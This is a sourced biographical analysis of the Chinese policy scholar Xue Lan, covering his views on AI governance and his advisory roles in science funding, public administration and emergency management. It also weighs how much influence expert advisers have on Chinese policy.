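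*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him at the end of July, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and found loss of control the most concerning. He said humans must keep ultimate control of AI and avoid a stage at which it keeps improving itself without human engineers. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he explained the danger of self-improvement but did not say yes or no. He also praised Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight" and the Party's ability to learn and adapt.

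Xue's October 2026 article on global AI governance is also close to official positions. He presents Xi's proposals as a systematic answer to the world's concerns and accuses technologically leading countries of using governance language to disguise technology blockades. But he also makes the practical suggestions that countries could recognize each other's safety tests, and that China and the United States could begin their talks on AI with a way to notify each other of risks from frontier models.

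### Did he speak for the state?

Xue formally took part in these events as a scholar, and his remarks did not commit the Chinese government to anything. I-AIIG's account of the Washington meeting introduces him as its dean and does not mention the committee. At the meeting, he described himself as a lifelong student of science and technology policy. In translation, *People's Daily* also identified him by his Tsinghua titles.

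Xue seems to speak for himself, within limits that the state accepts. He explained and largely defended Chinese policy in Washington, and his statements in *People's Daily* and in the October article support the leadership's program. He may agree with it, but as a scholar with several official posts, he also has reasons to be careful about where he disagrees. His 2024 criticism of Chinese AI companies shows that he had some room to be frank, though he was mainly criticizing industry and investors.

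The committee is advisory, but foreign audiences can easily give the chair's title more weight than that. Kuo introduced Xue as chair of the national committee and as one of the "intellectual architects" of agile governance in Chinese policymaking. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), the introduction to a translated speech on AI and society, also gives the title without explaining that the committee is advisory. "National" and "chair" together may suggest a regulator to readers used to government commissions that can make rules.

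Foreign descriptions of the committee's documents have the same problem. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the American database AGORA, calls the Principles "aspirational" but labels them as enacted by China's central government. Verdict, a technology news site, attributed the Norms to the science ministry and described their release as part of China's AI "regulations". New America more accurately describes the committee as an expert group linked to the ministry.

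## Posts in science policy, research assessment and emergency management

Xue joined a committee on research funding before the government set up the AI governance committee. He also helps assess university programs in public administration. He has published on emergencies since at least 2003, though he has no known government post in that field.

### The committee on research funding

The National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review originated in a December 2014 reform of research funding. Its English name closely matches the Chinese name of a body in the State Council's reform plan, 战略咨询与综合评审委员会.

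Central ministries had been setting up research programs since the early 1980s. Explaining the reform, the science and finance ministries said the programs had multiplied without an overall design. Many overlapped, and scientists applied for money in several places at once. The reform sorted the programs into five groups. It covered nearly 40 departments and more than half of the central government's civilian research funding, according to *863、973计划将终止 中国科研资助体系面临重大改革* (2015), an article in the Chinese science journal 科技导报. The 863 program for high technology, which had run for nearly 30 years, and the 973 program for basic science, which had run for nearly 20, became part of a new National Key R&D Program.

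Ministries also stopped managing individual projects. Professional agencies took over applications and reviews, while the ministries kept strategy, planning and oversight. The committee was to advise on these larger choices. In March 2015, the science minister, Wan Gang, said that a special review committee would consider "each and every" science program, according to China Daily's *Government takes back seat in science programs* (2015). He was probably referring to this committee.

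Under the reform plan, the committee comments on the national science strategy, the mix of programs and the choice of "special projects" (重点专项), which normally run for five years and contain many smaller research projects. It also suggests rules for reviewing applications and can review exceptionally large projects if the ministries ask.

The 2017 rules for the National Key R&D Program show where its advice came in the process:

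1. The science ministry drafted the overall plan with other departments and local governments.
2. The committee reviewed the draft.
3. A conference of ministries, led by the science ministry, considered the plan.
4. The science ministry and other departments then drew up a detailed plan for each special project. The committee reviewed this too and recommended which projects to start first.
5. The conference considered the detailed plans and sent the projects it supported to higher authorities for approval.

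Ministries had to ask for the committee's opinion before the conference met, whereas a counselor's report may reach officials who never asked for it. But the committee could not approve or block a project.

By the end of 2017, the National Key R&D Program had started 50 special projects, including 15 in high technology and 17 in health, the environment and other social fields, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *国家重点研发计划 2017 年度实施情况*. One dealt with public safety and emergency equipment, a subject close to Xue's research on crises. There is no public evidence of what he said about this or any other project.

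### Membership of the funding committee

The committee's members are senior experts from science, industry and economics. The conference of ministries considers who should sit on it, and the science and finance ministries evaluate its performance. The science ministry thus helps choose and evaluate the people who comment on its plans, which may discourage blunt criticism. The reform plan does not specify the number of members or the length of their terms.

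Preparations for the committee were due to start in 2014, according to Jinan University. Xue was a member by the time he stepped down as dean of SPPM in November 2018, so he joined between those dates. An undated biography from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists him as both a member of this committee and chair of the AI governance committee, so it must date from 2019 or later.

Xue published an article on reforming the government's science funding system in the third 2014 issue of 科学与社会, according to Baidu Baike. The title shows that he was working on the subject in the year of the reform, but not what he recommended. The main changes were known before the State Council issued the plan, since 科技导报 quotes an October 2014 comment in *Nature* on the end of the 863 and 973 programs. Xue could have been among the experts the two ministries consulted while drafting the plan, but it is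 at least as likely that his expertise earned him a seat afterwards.

The committee may no longer exist. In March 2024 the science and finance ministries replaced the 2017 rules. The new rules do not mention the old committee, and a National Science and Technology Advisory Committee (国家科技咨询委) now reviews the plans for special projects. Xue may have left before the change, since Schwarzman College's list of his posts omitted the old committee in October 2022. No biography lists him as a member of the new one.

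### The public administration group

Xue is joint convener of a group that assesses university programs in public administration. The group belongs to the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council, which oversees Chinese universities' right to award degrees. The committee answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, but the group does not advise the cabinet on technology or on how to run the government.

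The Blavatnik School calls Xue convener of the "State Council Public Administration Disciplinary Review Committee". "Disciplinary" here refers to the academic discipline of public administration, not to punishing officials.

In 2017, Chongqing University, which could already award master's degrees in public administration, applied to award doctorates. On the application form, designed by the Academic Degrees Committee's office, universities could count only full-time staff, and only publications, patents and prizes on which the university was the first institution named. Applicants had to report five years of results and the research money they had received. They also had to describe their areas of specialization, and the discipline's basic requirements determined how many they needed.

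Standards like these can shape a field, because a department that wants to train doctoral students has a strong reason to hire full-time researchers and lead its own projects. They affect government policy much less directly, mainly through graduates who become officials or advisers.

The assessors are academics from the same field. Another member, Xu Xiaolin, is a professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, according to Macao Polytechnic University's *Adjunct Professors*. Xue was also in charge of the public administration entries in an official list of scientific terms in 2016, and in 2018 he published an article with Zhang Fan on giving the discipline a more Chinese vocabulary.

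### Crisis research and SARS

Xue published *Crisis Management* (危机管理), written with Zhang Qiang and Zhong Kaibin, in May 2003, while China was still fighting SARS. The subtitle refers to a country in transition, so the book probably covers more than disease. Given how long books take to write, the three had probably started it before the outbreak became a national emergency.

In *Public Health Emergency Command System of China*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2021) compared how the authorities organized the responses to SARS, H1N1 flu and COVID-19. After SARS, China built an emergency system of "one contingency plan and three sets of institutions", the three sets being the organizations in charge, their working procedures and the law. Xue and his colleagues concluded that the command system had improved but still had problems with its leadership and operation. They recommended better coordination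 between departments, stronger emergency law, a larger role for expert advice and a clearer division of duties between central and local government.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government, funded the study as a consulting project, so officials may have received its findings. The study is the clearest link between Xue's crisis research and official advice.

Several later measures resemble what crisis researchers were asking for. China issued a national emergency plan in 2006, passed an Emergency Response Law in 2007 and created a Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018. But SARS had exposed the weaknesses of the old system, so the government had good reason to act without Xue's book. The influence of the 2021 study is also hard to establish, because the legislature's 2024 revision of the Emergency Response Law followed both the study's call for stronger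 law and COVID-19.

Xue's biographies do not mention him serving on an official expert group for SARS or for emergency management in general. He is chief expert of Tsinghua's emergency management research base, but that is a university title. The biographies list many minor posts, so they would probably include a long-standing government post, though a temporary group from 2003 could easily have since been removed.

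### The January 2014 meeting

Xue's meeting with Premier Li Keqiang on 17 January 2014 was a consultation and gave him no post. Li held similar meetings with different guests, including the economist Wu Jinglian in January 2015, according to the State Council (2015), and Gao Peiyong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in January 2020, according to another State Council report.

Tanaka Osamu's Japanese summary of the 2014 meeting lists Xue as one of six scholars and economists among the guests. Four companies, including the technology firms Tencent and Xiaomi, also sent representatives. Tsinghua University reported that Xue made three proposals, on social regulation (usually rules that protect health, safety and the environment), market conditions for innovation, and pay in fields such as education and medicine.

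At least two of these were close to his research. Later in 2014 he published an article with Zhang Fan on a system of social regulation in which society takes part, and another with three co-authors on problems with Chinese researchers' pay. The meeting is therefore a rare case where both his advice and the related research are public.

Li similarly said the government should let go of matters it should not manage, use tough measures to secure fair competition and leave room for new kinds of business. He may have been responding to Xue, but he already favoured this approach and had been cutting government approvals since he became premier in 2013.

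The final report in March 2014 also overlapped with the proposals. Li promised closer supervision of markets as approvals were cut, and support for innovation by companies. He also promised performance-related pay in public institutions, which include most schools and hospitals, and a pay system suited to the work of medical staff. The pledge on pay is the closest match because it is the most specific. However, the guests were commenting on an existing draft, which may already have included the pledge. The State Council held a full meeting on the report six days later, which left little time for major changes.

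### Does access to officials bring influence?

In *Does “Revolving Door” Matter?*, Zhu Xufeng, Xue's colleague at SPPM and co-author, studied this question using a 2004 survey sent to the leaders of 1,124 Chinese think tanks. He used 288 replies, a response rate of 25.6%. Government-sponsored institutes sent 161 of them and university-affiliated institutes 127.

Zhu measured think tanks' influence on decision makers, academics and the media by counting activities and results, including how often government leaders commented on a think tank's work. These comments were much rarer than the other signs of influence, and leaders seldom responded to the internal reports they received. To measure personal networks, he asked the think tank leaders how many officials and journalists they knew, and how many outside positions and memberships they held.

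Think tank leaders with larger networks reported more influence on decision makers and the media. A leader's experience in another sector, such as government, did not make a think tank more influential, and leaders who had changed sectors had smaller networks. Zhu argues that this is because connections in China depend heavily on a person's current position, so officials lose many of their connections when they leave office.

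Xue fits this study's profile of an influential expert, since he has worked at a university throughout his career in China and holds many outside positions. But Zhu counted such positions as part of a person's network, so the finding cannot show whether any particular post adds influence. The influence may also have come before the positions, since officials want to meet experts whose work they already value.

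The survey's main weakness is that think tank leaders reported their own influence and had reason to exaggerate it. Zhu checked his sample against official data, which helps show that the institutes were typical but not that their answers were accurate. Even accurate answers would measure attention more than changes in policy, because a political leader's comment shows only that the leader noticed a report, and the government may still have done something else. The survey is also more than twenty years old.

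Xue and Zhu also traced the origins of the government's campaign to develop think tanks. According to a summary by On Think Tanks, they found that an internal report from the State Council's Development Research Center created the opportunity for the campaign in 2013. The report led Xi Jinping to call for more consultation and better think tanks. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it connects a particular report to a leader's decision. But the center is part of the government, and Xue and Zhu also stressed that the policy took a long time to develop, so the report was not the only cause.

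Much of this research comes from people with a stake in the subject. *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics* (2023), a review of several books, points out that the main authors, including Zhu, work at think tanks. They know the system well, but they benefit if readers believe think tanks matter.

In *Independence and influence*, Menegazzi is more skeptical about the campaign. She argues that the leadership seems to want more control over think tanks, which could make them more inclined to serve the Party's interests. If she is right, closer ties with officials may change experts' advice more than government policy, and a match between the two would be even harder to interpret.
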